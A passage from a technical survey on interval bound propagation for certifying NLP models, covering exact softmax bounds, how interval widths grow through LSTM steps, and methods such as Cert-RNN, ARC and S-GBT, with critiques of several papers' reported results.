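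A weighted mixture, ga + (1 − g)b with g between 0 and 1, has a similar problem. The gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM, updates its state with mixtures of this form. If a = b = 1 and g ranges over [0.2, 0.8], the mixture equals 1 for every g. But g and 1 − g both have the interval [0.2, 0.8], so interval arithmetic bounds the sum by [0.4, 1.6]. Reaching the lower limit would require both weights to be 0.2, but they always sum to 1.

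Small errors of this kind can build up when an expression uses the same variable many times. In one of Goldsztejn's examples, a 2 × 2 matrix has one uncertain entry, t, in [−3, −2]. The corresponding entry of the matrix exponential is eᵗ, which lies between about 0.05 and 0.14. Evaluating the power series 1 + t + t²/2 + … up to the tenth power with interval arithmetic gives [−6.26, 6.44]. The interval for each power of t is exact here, so all the looseness comes from adding the powers as if they were unrelated.

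### Rewriting the expression

Sometimes a different formula for the same quantity repeats fewer variables. Goldsztejn compares x + xy with x(1 + y) for x in [0, 1] and y in [−1, 0]. The first form gives [−1, 1], while the second contains each variable only once and gives the exact range, [0, 1]. In general, taking out a common factor never makes an interval wider.

The mixture equals b + g(a − b). If a and b are known numbers, g is the only uncertain quantity and occurs once, so the interval is exact. With a = b = 1, this form gives 1 + g × 0 = 1. With a = 3 and b = 1, it gives 1 + 2g, or [1.4, 2.6], while the original form gives [0.8, 3.2].

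If a and b are intervals, rewriting the mixture ga + (1 − g)b as b + g(a − b) still leaves some looseness, because b now occurs twice. Whether the rewriting helps depends on how uncertain b is. With g in [0.2, 0.8] and both a and b in [0.9, 1], the mixture also lies in [0.9, 1]. The original form gives [0.36, 1.6] and the rewritten one gives [0.82, 1.08]. If a and b range over [0, 1] instead, the original form gives [0, 1.6] and the rewritten one gives [−0.8, 1.8], which is worse. Both intervals are sound, so a program can compute both and keep the larger lower limit and the smaller upper limit.

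A single mixture can be bounded exactly. It is linear in each of g, a and b when the other two are fixed, so the argument for the four-corner rule extends to three variables, and the extremes lie among eight corners. Because g and 1 − g are never negative, raising a or b never lowers the mixture. The lower limit is therefore the smaller of the two values found by setting a and b to their lower limits and g to each end of its interval. The upper limit is the larger of the two values found with a and b at their upper limits. This gives [0.9, 1] and [0, 1] in the two examples. The method still treats g, a and b as independent, although in a text model one word often affects all three.

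Checking corners becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. When fixed weight matrices transform two word vectors before their dot product, the attention score is a sum of terms bᵢⱼxᵢyⱼ, with fixed weights bᵢⱼ, in which each xᵢ and yⱼ can occur many times. Goldsztejn cites a proof that finding the range of such a sum to within a fixed accuracy is NP-hard, even if every xᵢ and yⱼ varies independently. Practical methods therefore have to accept some looseness. Bounding each product between two planes instead of two constants preserves some of the dependence between terms that share a factor.

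## Bounding softmax

Softmax, which turns an attention layer's scores into weights, also appears in the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers minimise in training. For scores s₁, …, sₙ, the i-th output is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

Evaluating this formula piece by piece with interval arithmetic gives sound but loose bounds. If three scores each range over [0, 1], the numerator lies in [1, e] and the denominator in [3, 3e], so the quotient lies in [0.12, 0.91]. To reach 0.91, sᵢ would have to be 1 in the numerator and 0 in the denominator, a contradiction that a dedicated rule avoids.

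### Exact limits for each output

Write Z for the denominator. The quotient rule gives the derivatives of pᵢ with respect to its own score and to any other score sₖ:

∂pᵢ/∂sᵢ = (exp(sᵢ)Z − exp(sᵢ)²)/Z² = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

∂pᵢ/∂sₖ = −exp(sᵢ)exp(sₖ)/Z² = −pᵢpₖ

With two or more scores, every softmax output lies strictly between 0 and 1. The derivative of an output is therefore positive with respect to its own score and negative with respect to any other score, so the output rises with its own score and falls as any other rises.

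Now let each score sⱼ range over [lⱼ, uⱼ]. Start from any permitted scores, raise sᵢ to uᵢ, and lower the others to their lower limits one at a time. No step makes pᵢ smaller, so its largest value is

upper limit of pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(uᵢ) + sum of exp(lⱼ) over j ≠ i)

Moving every score the opposite way gives the smallest value:

lower limit of pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / (exp(lᵢ) + sum of exp(uⱼ) over j ≠ i)

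Jia and colleagues used these lower and upper limits on softmax outputs to carry intervals through attention. Both limits are exact for a box of scores, because each occurs at one of the box's corners. For three scores in [0, 1], every output lies between 1/(1 + 2e) ≈ 0.155 and e/(e + 2) ≈ 0.576.

### The lost sum

The three upper limits add up to 1.73 and the three lower limits to 0.47, although the outputs always add up to 1. The limits can't all occur together because, for example, the largest p₁ requires s₂ = 0 and the largest p₂ requires s₂ = 1.

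IBP passes only the intervals to the next layer, so it loses this constraint. If the next step adds the first two outputs, adding their intervals gives [0.31, 1.15]. But p₁ + p₂ equals 1 − p₃, so the exact range is [0.42, 0.84]. The intervals of the individual outputs are already exact here, so the constraint helps only when a later step combines several outputs, as attention does when it uses them to weight a sum of vectors. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) solves this problem by exact optimisation.

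Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the constraint to find the smallest total weight that a group of words can receive. They set every output to its lower limit, then distribute the weight needed to bring the total to 1, giving as much as possible to words outside the group. In the example, they have 0.534 left to distribute. The third output can take 0.421 of it, so the remaining 0.113 must go to the first two, which raises their total from 0.311 to 0.424.

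*STR-Cert* (2024), a method for verifying models that read text in images, instead restores the constraint by replacing one output with 1 minus the sum of the others. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) enforced the constraint before either paper, as Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*.

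### Computing the limits without overflow

In single precision, a number format common in neural-network programs, exp(89) is already too large to store. Jia and colleagues therefore compute the logarithm of each limit and exponentiate only at the end. The logarithm of the upper limit is

uᵢ − log(exp(uᵢ) + sum of exp(lⱼ) over j ≠ i)

A standard library function, logsumexp, computes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials safely. It subtracts the largest entry m from every entry before exponentiating, and adds m back after taking the logarithm:

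logsumexp(v) = m + log(exp(v₁ − m) + … + exp(vₙ − m))

No exponent is now above zero, so nothing overflows.

A second difficulty is speed. The sum in the upper limit leaves out a different lᵢ for each output, so a direct program needs n separate sums. Jia and colleagues add and subtract exp(lᵢ), which rewrites the sum as

(exp(uᵢ) − exp(lᵢ)) + (exp(l₁) + … + exp(lₙ))

All outputs share the second bracket, so the program computes its logarithm, L = logsumexp(l₁, …, lₙ), only once. For the first bracket it needs

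Dᵢ = log(exp(uᵢ) − exp(lᵢ)) = uᵢ + log(1 − exp(−wᵢ))

where wᵢ = uᵢ − lᵢ is the width of the score's interval. The logarithm of the upper limit is then uᵢ − logsumexp(Dᵢ, L). Every step acts on whole arrays, which suits the hardware that runs neural networks.

The term log(1 − exp(−w)) loses accuracy at both extremes. For w = 20, exp(−w) is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and in single precision subtracting it from 1 leaves exactly 1. For w = 10⁻⁸, exp(−w) itself rounds to 1, and the subtraction leaves 0. Two library functions avoid these errors. The function log1p(x) computes log(1 + x) accurately for x near 0, and expm1(x) does the same for exp(x) − 1. The program uses

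- log1p(−exp(−w)) if w is greater than log 2, about 0.693
- log(−expm1(−w)) otherwise

At w = log 2, exp(−w) is exactly one half, midway between the two problem cases.

For three scores in [0, 1], L is log 3 = 1.099. The width is 1, so the program uses log1p and finds Dᵢ = 1 − 0.459 = 0.541. Then logsumexp(0.541, 1.099) = 1.551, and exp(1 − 1.551) = 0.576, as before.

The same rearrangement fails for the lower limit because it would require the logarithm of exp(lᵢ) − exp(uᵢ), and that difference is never positive. Jia and colleagues instead apply logsumexp to the upper limits of all the other scores, then combine the result with lᵢ.

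### Scores with equal endpoints

If a score is certain, its two endpoints are equal, so wᵢ is 0 and Dᵢ is log 0, or minus infinity. The forward pass still returns the right limit, because logsumexp(−∞, L) = L. In training, however, the gradient calculation multiplies the logarithm's infinite slope at 0 by the zero weight that logsumexp gives this entry, which produces NaN (not a number). One NaN can spread through the gradient and corrupt every weight in the network.

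Scores with zero-width intervals are common, since many words have no substitutes, but the formulas of Jia and colleagues do not treat them separately. Summing over the other scores directly, as for the lower limit, avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Replacing a zero width with a tiny positive number inside Dᵢ also removes the infinity, but it makes the denominator slightly too large and the upper limit slightly too small, so the bound is no longer strictly sound.

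Programs often hide padding positions by setting their scores to minus infinity, but subtracting minus infinity from itself gives NaN, even in the forward pass. A large negative number avoids this and still hides the positions if its exponential rounds to zero.

### A term shared by all the scores

Adding the same number c to every score multiplies the numerator and the denominator of softmax by exp(c), so the outputs stay the same. IBP cannot use this fact because it stores each score's interval separately. Suppose there are three scores, all equal to t, which ranges over [0, 1]. Every output is 1/3 for any t, but the interval formulas give [0.155, 0.576]. If t ranges over [0, 5], they give [0.003, 0.987], which is nearly the full range of possible softmax outputs.

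Attention scores often have such a shared term. A dot-product score is q · kⱼ, where q is the query vector, shared by all the scores, and kⱼ is the key vector of word j. If the keys have a common part k, every score contains q · k. Uncertainty in q then widens every score's interval through this term, even though the term has no effect on the softmax outputs.

Dividing the numerator and denominator of pᵢ by exp(sᵢ) removes the shared term:

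pᵢ = 1 / (1 + sum of exp(sⱼ − sᵢ) over j ≠ i)

Only differences between scores remain. If each difference sⱼ − sᵢ lies in [aⱼ, bⱼ], then pᵢ lies between

1 / (1 + sum of exp(bⱼ)) and 1 / (1 + sum of exp(aⱼ))

When the three scores move together, both differences are exactly 0, and both limits equal 1/(1 + 1 + 1) = 1/3.

The new form gives tighter limits only if the program bounds each difference directly, before it discards how the scores depend on the same inputs. Subtracting the score intervals gives [lⱼ − uᵢ, uⱼ − lᵢ], and substituting these values leads back to the original limits. Bounding the differences directly is easy after an affine layer. Suppose two scores are 3h and 2h, with h in [0, 1]. Their intervals are [0, 3] and [0, 2], which put the first output in [0.12, 0.95]. The difference s₂ − s₁ simplifies to −h, which lies in [−1, 0] and puts the output in its exact range, [0.50,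 0.73].

Bounding the differences between scores can give tighter softmax bounds even when a shared term accounts for only part of the uncertainty. For example, let each of three scores be the sum of a shared term t in [0, 1] and its own independent number in [0, 0.1]. Bounding each score separately puts each softmax output in [0.14, 0.60], while bounding the differences puts it in [0.31, 0.36].

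With three or more scores, the difference form can still be loose, since the differences may depend on one another. For the scores 0, t and −t, with t in [−1, 1], the first output lies between 0.245 and 0.333, but both methods give [0.155, 0.576] because neither accounts for the second and third scores moving in opposite directions. The difference form also has many more quantities to bound, as 200 scores form 19,900 pairs.

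The difference form predates the 2026 work. Wei and colleagues stated both limits in terms of difference bounds and noted that these can be tighter than bounds obtained by subtracting score intervals. They traced the upper limit to a 2020 paper by Bitterwolf and colleagues, and cited Bonaert and colleagues for using the same form of softmax. *GaLileo*, a method based on linear bounds, also aimed to account for dependencies among softmax's inputs.

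### Keeping track of what the scores share

A program can keep the shared terms by writing every quantity as a polynomial in symbols α₁, α₂, …, each ranging over [−1, 1]. If two scores both equal the same t in [0, 1], each becomes 0.5 + 0.5α₁, and their difference is exactly 0. A set described this way is called a polynomial zonotope.

Zhang and colleagues use polynomial zonotopes to study attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. They ask, for example, whether a head always gives the most weight to the same word when the word vectors move slightly. If the queries and keys are linear in the symbols, the scores are quadratic. Subtracting one score from another cancels the terms they share through the query, and the bounds on the difference go into the formula above.

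One version of these difference bounds is called exact, but it is computed by running a local search from several starting points. The search can miss the true maximum of a quadratic, and an upper bound below that maximum is unsound. A looser bound, which is always sound, adds up the largest possible value of each term, using the fact that α² lies in [0, 1].

The paper proves which word gets the most weight without bounding softmax, because softmax preserves the order of the scores. In the first layer of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, its bound on score differences proved the top word stable in 70.2% of cases, compared with 52.3% for IBP. A search for counterexamples found none in 72.7% of cases, so the method proved nearly all the cases it could have. However, each coordinate of the word vectors could move by only 0.001. By the paper's calibration, this is a few per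 cent of the distance to the nearest different word, so the proofs don't cover word substitutions.

Some results for deeper layers and for the model's final output are evidence of robustness but not proof, because they rely on errors estimated from random samples and multiplied by a safety factor. Two of the GPT-2 certificates were false with a factor of 1.5, and Zhang and colleagues raised it to 2.

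Restoring the sum-to-one constraint also narrowed the output bounds. Zhang and colleagues measured their average width on a small two-layer transformer, using three inputs. When each input coordinate could move by 0.01, IBP gave a width of 63.7, while polynomial zonotopes gave 1.10 without the constraint and 0.70 with it. At 0.1, the constraint reduced the zonotope width from 4,481 to 656, still far wider than the 76.6 from IBP. Adding a second constraint, from a layer that standardises each vector, reduced it to 7.6.

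### Softmax as a chain of simpler functions

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, carry the symbols through softmax itself. For three scores, let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between the other two scores and sᵢ. Then

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(M)), where M = d₁ + log(1 + exp(d₂ − d₁))

The only nonlinear steps are now log(1 + exp(x)) and the sigmoid, which are both functions of a single number. The method replaces each with a polynomial and adds a proven limit on the error. Approximating the exponentials directly would be riskier. The true denominator is always above 1, but on a wide range of scores the error could make its bounds include zero, and its reciprocal would then have no finite bound.

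Their test uses three scores, 1.5, 0 and −1, each of which can move independently by up to r. The first class wins whenever r is below 0.75. Polynomials of degree 4 prove this up to r = 0.622, compared with 0.456 for the paper's interval baseline. That baseline is weak because it applies interval arithmetic to the formula with M, in which d₁ occurs twice. The exact softmax limits derived earlier prove the result up to about 0.69, better than any polynomial result reported for this example. Comparing the scores directly gives the full 0.75.

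Testing on independent scores puts shared symbols at a disadvantage, because the scores have no common terms to cancel. Xie and Alanwar also certified a classifier of handwritten digits against changes in brightness and contrast, which affect all the pixels together, while interval arithmetic certified nothing in that test.

The paper states in one passage that softmax has "no sound set-level treatment in the literature", which is wrong. The interval formulas of Jia and colleagues bound softmax over a box, and Bonaert and colleagues bounded it over zonotopes, the linear counterpart of polynomial zonotopes. The abstract makes the narrower claim that, to the authors' knowledge, this is the first polynomial treatment, and it acknowledges the earlier linear ones.

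Even the narrower claim needs a qualification, because *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, which Xie and Alanwar co-wrote, also approximates softmax weights with polynomials. But its stated error limit can fail when scores change a lot. If two scores move from (−5, 0) to (0, 0), the first output rises from 0.007 to 0.5. The approximation gives 0.04, so the error is 0.46, which exceeds the stated limit of 0.08. The claim to be first is therefore more plausible if it covers only polynomial methods whose error limits hold over wide ranges of scores.

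## Carrying intervals through an LSTM

IBP can bound an LSTM using only the rules for affine layers, monotone functions and products. The difficulty is the length of the computation, because a 200-word review takes 200 steps and each step starts from the intervals the previous one produced.

### One time step

An LSTM carries two vectors from word to word. The cell state c is its memory, and the hidden state h is what it passes to other layers. At word t, the network first computes four affine functions of the word vector xₜ and the previous hidden state hₜ₋₁. Each has the form

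a = Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b

with its own weights W and U and its own bias b. The sigmoid turns three of them into the forget gate fₜ, the input gate iₜ and the output gate oₜ. The function tanh turns the fourth into the candidate gₜ, which is new content for the cell. The network then updates its two states, multiplying coordinate by coordinate:

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ

hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ)

The code that Jia and colleagues released bounds these quantities in the same order:

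1. Apply the affine rule to the word's box and to the box for hₜ₋₁, and add the results. This gives intervals for the four gate inputs.
2. Evaluate the sigmoid or tanh at both ends of each interval.
3. Bound fₜcₜ₋₁ and iₜgₜ with the four-corner rule, and add the two intervals to get the interval for cₜ.
4. Evaluate tanh at both ends of that interval, and multiply the result by the interval for oₜ.

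Suppose that, for one coordinate, the forget gate lies in [0.7, 0.9], the input gate in [0.3, 0.6], the candidate in [−0.2, 0.5], the old cell state in [−0.5, 1] and the output gate in [0.4, 0.8]. The rules then give

- fₜcₜ₋₁ in [−0.45, 0.9]
- iₜgₜ in [−0.12, 0.3]
- cₜ in [−0.57, 1.2]
- tanh(cₜ) in about [−0.52, 0.83]
- hₜ in about [−0.41, 0.67]

The cell's interval was 1.5 wide before the step and is 1.77 wide after it.

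The gates' lower limits had no effect on this result. A gate is never negative, so if the other factor's interval contains zero, both ends of the product's interval are calculated from the gate's upper limit. A program could use this to halve the number of multiplications, but the released code computes all four products of the endpoints.

The code also handles bidirectional LSTMs by running a second LSTM backwards through the text and joining the two hidden states at each word. At padding positions, it leaves both states' intervals unchanged. The code runs more slowly than a standard LSTM, partly because it can't use the specialised GPU library that speeds up ordinary recurrent networks.

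### Why the bounds become loose

The bounds on each product in an LSTM step are exact if the factors vary independently within their intervals, but the gates and the candidate all depend on the same word and the same previous hidden state. Suppose the input gate is σ(s) and the candidate is tanh(s), with s in [−1, 1]. The true range of their product is about [−0.21, 0.56], but IBP multiplies [0.27, 0.73] by [−0.76, 0.76] and gets [−0.56, 0.56]. To reach the lower end, s would have to be 1 in the gate and −1 in the candidate.

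The forget gate and the old cell state are also linked, because the gate depends on hₜ₋₁, which the network computed from cₜ₋₁.

Repetition makes this worse, since every step encloses the hidden state in a new box. The effect is easy to see in a simplified recurrence with two hidden units, no gates and no new input:

new h₁ = 0.6h₁ + 0.6h₂

new h₂ = −0.6h₁ + 0.6h₂

Each step rotates the pair by 45 degrees and shrinks it to 85% of its length. After 20 steps, both units' true ranges are 0.037 times their starting width. The affine rule uses the absolute values of the weights, so it multiplies both widths by 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 at every step. After 20 steps, its intervals are 38 times their starting width, which is about a thousand times too wide.

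### How the widths develop over time

The width of a gate's product has an exact formula. Let the forget gate range over [f, F] and the cell state over [l, u]. If the cell's interval contains zero, the product ranges from Fl to Fu, so its width is F(u − l). If l is positive, the product ranges from fl to Fu, and

Fu − fl = F(u − l) + l(F − f)

The negative case mirrors this one. Write d for the distance from zero to the nearest point of the cell's interval, which is 0 if the interval contains zero. All cases then follow one rule:

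width(fₜcₜ₋₁) = F · width(cₜ₋₁) + d · width(fₜ)

The same rule applies to the input gate, with upper limit I, and the candidate, whose interval lies at a distance d′ from zero. Adding the two products gives a recursion for the cell:

width(cₜ) = F · width(cₜ₋₁) + d · width(fₜ) + I · width(gₜ) + d′ · width(iₜ)

In the worked step, both distances are 0, and the width is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 1.77.

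The first term shrinks old uncertainty, because F is below 1. The other terms add new uncertainty, some from the current word and some from the previous hidden state. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so the candidate's interval is no wider than its input's. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so a gate's interval is at most a quarter as wide as its input's.

For a single-unit LSTM whose intervals all contain zero, these facts combine into a simple condition. Let w and u now be the candidate's weights on the word and on the previous hidden state, and let O be the output gate's upper limit. The hidden state's interval is then at most O times as wide as the cell's, so

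width(cₜ) ≤ (F + I · O · |u|) · width(cₜ₋₁) + I · |w| · width(xₜ)

If the factor in brackets is below 1, uncertainty from earlier words fades. With F = 0.9, I = 0.6, O = 0.8 and u = 0.1, the factor is 0.948, and the width never exceeds about 19 times the most that any one word adds. Raising u to 0.5 increases the factor to 1.14, so the width can grow 14-fold in 20 steps even if none of those words can change. Lowering F to 0.5 then reduces the factor to 0.74.

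In a layer with many units, the sum of the absolute recurrent weights into a unit replaces |u|. A hundred weights of size 0.05 add up to 5, which raises the factor to 3.3 with the gate limits above. The condition also understates how fast intervals widen in cells that store large values. If a cell's interval lies near 5, a forget gate whose interval is 0.1 wide adds about 0.5 to the cell's width at every step.

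The growth can't continue exponentially, because tanh and the sigmoid are bounded. The hidden state's interval stays within [−1, 1], and the cell's limits move outwards by at most 1 per step. But once every hidden coordinate has an interval close to [−1, 1], the bounds give almost no information about the text.

The released code for the gated recurrent unit (GRU) lacks this protection. The GRU's new state is (1 − z)n + zh, a mixture of a candidate n and the old state h, and its true value stays in [−1, 1] if the state starts there. The code, however, bounds 1 − z and z separately. If z ranges over [0.2, 0.8] and n over [−1, 1], the upper bound at each step is 0.8 plus 0.8 times the previous one, so it climbs towards 4. Clipping the interval to [−1, 1] after each step would be sound and would prevent this.

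### Reading the last state or the average

A classifier can summarize the text with the LSTM's last hidden state or with the average of the hidden states at all positions. Jia and colleagues used averaging on IMDB. To bound the average, their code averages the lower limits and the upper limits separately, so the width of the resulting interval is the average of the widths at each position. If the widths grow steadily from 0.1 to 1.0 over ten words, the last state has width 1.0 and the average has width 0.55. If the widths level off early, averaging narrows the interval only slightly.

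If a classifier uses only the last state, an early word can affect the result only if the cell keeps its information to the end, which requires a forget gate close to 1. Such a gate also preserves the uncertainty from every word in between. Averaging the states lets an early word affect the result through the states near it, so the forget gates can be lower.

Averaging also loosens the bounds, because neighbouring states depend on many of the same words. If a substitution raises one state and lowers the next by the same amount, the true average stays the same, but its interval still widens.

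### A test of long-term memory

Jia and colleagues suspected that long computation paths would make LSTMs hard to certify, so they built an artificial task that requires memory. A sequence of words is labeled 1 if its first and last words are the same and 0 otherwise. The attacker may replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. An LSTM reads the sequence from left to right, and a two-layer network classifies its final hidden state.

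The 4,000 training sequences and 1,000 test sequences had 3 to 10 words each. The trained model reached 100% certified accuracy, meaning IBP proved every test prediction correct for all possible middle words.

This result required a staged training schedule. The model trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, on the ordinary loss alone. Over the next 50 epochs, the input intervals grew from zero to full width, and the weight of the worst-case bound in the training loss rose from 0 to 0.5. A final 17 epochs used the full settings. Without the initial period of ordinary training, the model got stuck in poor solutions. The model also needed 300 hidden units.

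The result shows that training can find weights for which interval bounds stay useful while the network carries information past words that could be anything. But the task suits IBP unusually well, because the attacker can change every word except the first and last, which are the only ones that matter. The network can protect its memory by making some cells ignore the middle words and others overwrite them. In a film review, the words that carry the sentiment often have substitutes, and the network can't ignore them.

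The sequences are also too short to show much about how interval widths grow over time, since at most eight uncertain words separate the first from the last. A forget gate of 0.95 keeps 66% of a stored value over eight steps, but only 0.004% over 200. A width that grows by 10% per step roughly doubles in eight steps, but 200 steps would widen the hidden intervals to their limits. On IMDB, where reviews can run to hundreds of words, the LSTM had lower certified accuracy than the simpler networks. Jia and colleagues suggest that this may be because looseness in the bounds is amplified along the sequence.

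### Bounding products between planes

A tighter approach keeps track of how each product depends on its factors. Recall that if x has centre c and radius r, and y has centre c′ and radius r′, the only nonlinear part of their product is the product of the two deviations, which lies between −rr′ and rr′. Therefore

c′x + cy − cc′ − rr′ ≤ xy ≤ c′x + cy − cc′ + rr′

The lower and upper bounds on the product xy are parallel planes over the rectangle of permitted pairs (x, y), and the product's surface lies between them. Later steps can combine the terms c′x and cy with other quantities that depend on the same inputs, so shared terms can cancel.

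For example, suppose every quantity in one coordinate depends only on an uncertain number α in [−1, 1]. The input gate is 0.5 + 0.2α, the candidate is 0.5α, and the part of the old cell that the forget gate keeps is −0.25α. The planes bound the product of gate and candidate to within 0.1 of 0.25α. Adding −0.25α cancels the linear part and leaves [−0.1, 0.1] for the new cell, whose true range is [0, 0.1]. Interval arithmetic adds [−0.35, 0.35] to [−0.25, 0.25] and gets [−0.6, 0.6].

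*POPQORN* (2019) applied linear bounds to plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs, and was designed to certify existing networks without special training. *Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) reports that POPQORN's search for suitable planes is very slow, and replaces it with explicit formulas. It also uses zonotopes, which track shared symbols such as α, so an affine layer adds no error.

Cert-RNN comes in two versions. The simpler one encloses the sigmoid, tanh and their product separately, adding a new error term each time. The main version bounds σ(x)tanh(y) as one function of x and y, which adds only one error term. Its bounding planes depend on which of nine cases the limits of x and y fall into. It bounds xσ(y), the form of the product between the old cell and the forget gate, in the same way.

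Du and colleagues tested networks that classify handwritten digits, with each image split into a sequence of frames. They measured a certified radius, the largest amount by which every coordinate of one input frame can change with the proof still holding. On a plain recurrent network with two frames and 32 hidden units, Cert-RNN's radius was on average 1.86 times POPQORN's. A plain recurrent network has no gates, so it never multiplies two uncertain quantities. The table shows the results for LSTMs with 32 hidden units.

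| Frames | POPQORN radius | Cert-RNN radius, separate enclosures | Cert-RNN radius, joint planes | POPQORN minutes | Cert-RNN minutes, joint planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0152 | 0.0132 | 0.0187 | 47 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.0147 | 0.0132 | 0.0176 | 150 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 0.0093 | 0.0071 | 0.0095 | 552 | 29 |
| 7 | 0.0054 | 0.0031 | 0.0056 | 1,523 | 91 |

Bounding the gate and tanh together clearly helps, since the version that bounds them separately does worse than POPQORN throughout. But Cert-RNN's advantage in radius falls from 23% with one frame to 4% with seven, and speed becomes its main benefit. Bounds that loosen with every step would also make the radii shrink as frames are added, so the shrinking radii don't establish Du and colleagues' conclusion that LSTMs with fewer steps are more robust.

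The Cert-RNN experiments also covered film reviews, toxic comments and web addresses, with average lengths between 22 words and 48 characters. For a plain recurrent network on the film reviews, Cert-RNN's radius was 0.0207 and POPQORN's was 0.0091. The two methods were not compared on LSTMs because POPQORN needed more than a day to certify a single word. Cert-RNN's radius for the film-review LSTM was 0.0080, with a reported running time of about 41 hours.

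These radii are hard to compare with the certificates of Jia and colleagues, because each radius measures a small movement of one word's vector while all the others stay fixed, and the size of that movement is not based on a substitution set. When Du and colleagues let all frames of the digit images change at once, the radius for a plain network with 14 frames fell from 0.0270 to 0.0127. They don't report this test for LSTMs.

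When Du and colleagues trained plain recurrent networks against worst-case bounds, most of the gain in certified radius came from using such a bound at all, and much less from making it tighter. They compared training with IBP to training with Cert-RNN's tighter bounds. On web addresses, the certified radius rose from 0.0361 to 0.0702 with IBP and to 0.0730 with Cert-RNN. On toxic comments, it rose from 0.0332 to 0.0428 with IBP and to 0.0436 with Cert-RNN.

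Ryou and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, choose the planes differently. They sample points on the surface, fit a plane by linear programming, and shift it until it is a valid bound over the whole region. They prepare several planes for each operation and use gradient descent to find the combination that best supports the claim they want to prove. They tested the method on images, speech and motion-sensor data, but not on text.

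### Sharing work between edited texts

Insertions and deletions move later words to new positions, so a box for each position no longer describes the permitted texts well. An LSTM can avoid this problem because its hidden and cell states contain everything it retains from the words so far. Two edited texts that lead to similar states can share the rest of the computation.

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) used this idea in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*. Their method, ARC, lets a user define the permitted edits and limit how often each may occur. These edits can include deleting a very common word, duplicating a word or replacing a word with a synonym.

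Deletions show how the sharing works. For every position i and every number of deletions k, the program stores one box containing all the states the LSTM can be in after i words of the original text with k of them deleted. There are two ways to arrive there:

- The attacker deletes word i. The states are those stored for i − 1 words and k − 1 deletions.
- The attacker keeps word i. The program takes the box for i − 1 words and k deletions and carries it through one LSTM step.

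The new box is the smallest one that contains both results. For a substitution, the LSTM step starts from the box around the word's substitutes. For a duplication, the program applies the step twice.

An attacker who can delete up to three words from a 200-word text has 1,333,501 ways to do so, but the program needs at most 800 LSTM steps. The bounds are looser as a result, because a shared box also contains states that no edited text produces, and ARC carries them through all the remaining steps. Bouri and colleagues note that ARC becomes less effective as the number of permitted substitutions grows. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni tested ARC on text classifiers.

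### Bounding derivatives

S-GBT, the 2026 method of Bouri and colleagues, limits how quickly the output can change. It extends a 2025 method by Bouri and Saoud, the growth bound matrix (GBM), which gives an upper limit Mⱼ on the absolute derivative of an output with respect to each input coordinate j. S-GBT adds a limit Tⱼₖ on each second derivative, which measures how the slope for coordinate j changes as coordinate k moves. If the input coordinates move by δ₁, δ₂, …, the paper proves that the output changes by at most

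(sum of Mⱼ|δⱼ|) + ½ (sum of Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|)

The formula is valid, but it cannot give a tighter certificate than the older method. Each Mⱼ limits the derivative everywhere in the permitted region, so if the region is a box, the first sum alone bounds the change, and the second sum can only make the bound larger. For tanh, M is 1 and T is about 0.77, so for a movement of 0.5, the bound on the output change is 0.5 using M alone and 0.6 using the combined formula.

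Second derivatives would help if the first sum used the slope at the original input. At x = 2, the slope of tanh is 0.07, and using that slope in the combined formula gives a limit of 0.13.

During training, Bouri and colleagues add the sums of all the M and T limits to the loss. For the LSTM, they derive these limits for a single cell, as a function of the current word and the two previous states. They apply the limits only to the last cell in each reading direction. A certificate for a whole text would also have to bound how much substitutions in earlier words can change those states.

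The experiments used bidirectional LSTMs and convolutional networks on IMDB and on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions on ten topics. The table gives the LSTM results as percentages, including accuracy under PWWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms from a dictionary database.

| Training | IMDB, original | IMDB, attack | Yahoo, original | Yahoo, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.1 | 0.2 | 74.7 | 12.2 |
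| IBP | 77.6 | 67.5 | 54.3 | 47.3 |
| GBM | 89.6 | 76.8 | 73.0 | 67.0 |
| S-GBT | 88.4 | 86.1 | 66.4 | 88.0 |

The abstract describes a gain of up to 23.4% in "certified robust accuracy". That figure is the convolutional network's gain in accuracy under attack on Yahoo, not a gain in certified accuracy.

On Yahoo, S-GBT's LSTM has a higher accuracy under attack (88.0%) than on the original texts. This is possible because the paper defines accuracy under attack as a share of the examples that the model classified correctly before the attack. As a share of all texts, S-GBT's accuracy under attack is about 58%, and GBM's falls from 67.0% to 49%. But the baseline figures may already cover all texts, since every baseline's accuracy under attack is below its accuracy on the original texts. If so, GBM's 67.0% would be higher than S-GBT's 58%.

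## Carrying intervals through an attention layer

In an LSTM, information about an early word passes through every later step, and the bounds can loosen at each one. An attention layer passes information directly between any two words, using the same few operations regardless of the text's length. The rules for affine layers, dot products and softmax cover all the operations except the final weighted sum, which needs a better rule of its own.

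### Scores, weights and weighted sums

The first attention network verified with IBP was the decomposable attention model. It performs natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. For example, the premise "A little boy in a blue shirt holding a toy" implies the hypothesis "A boy dressed in blue holds a toy".

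Let a₁, a₂, … be the word vectors of the premise and b₁, b₂, … those of the hypothesis. A small network F transforms each word vector separately, and the model scores each pair of words with a dot product:

eᵢⱼ = F(aᵢ) · F(bⱼ)

For premise word i, softmax turns the scores eᵢ₁, eᵢ₂, … into weights pᵢ₁, pᵢ₂, …, and the model adds up the hypothesis vectors with these weights:

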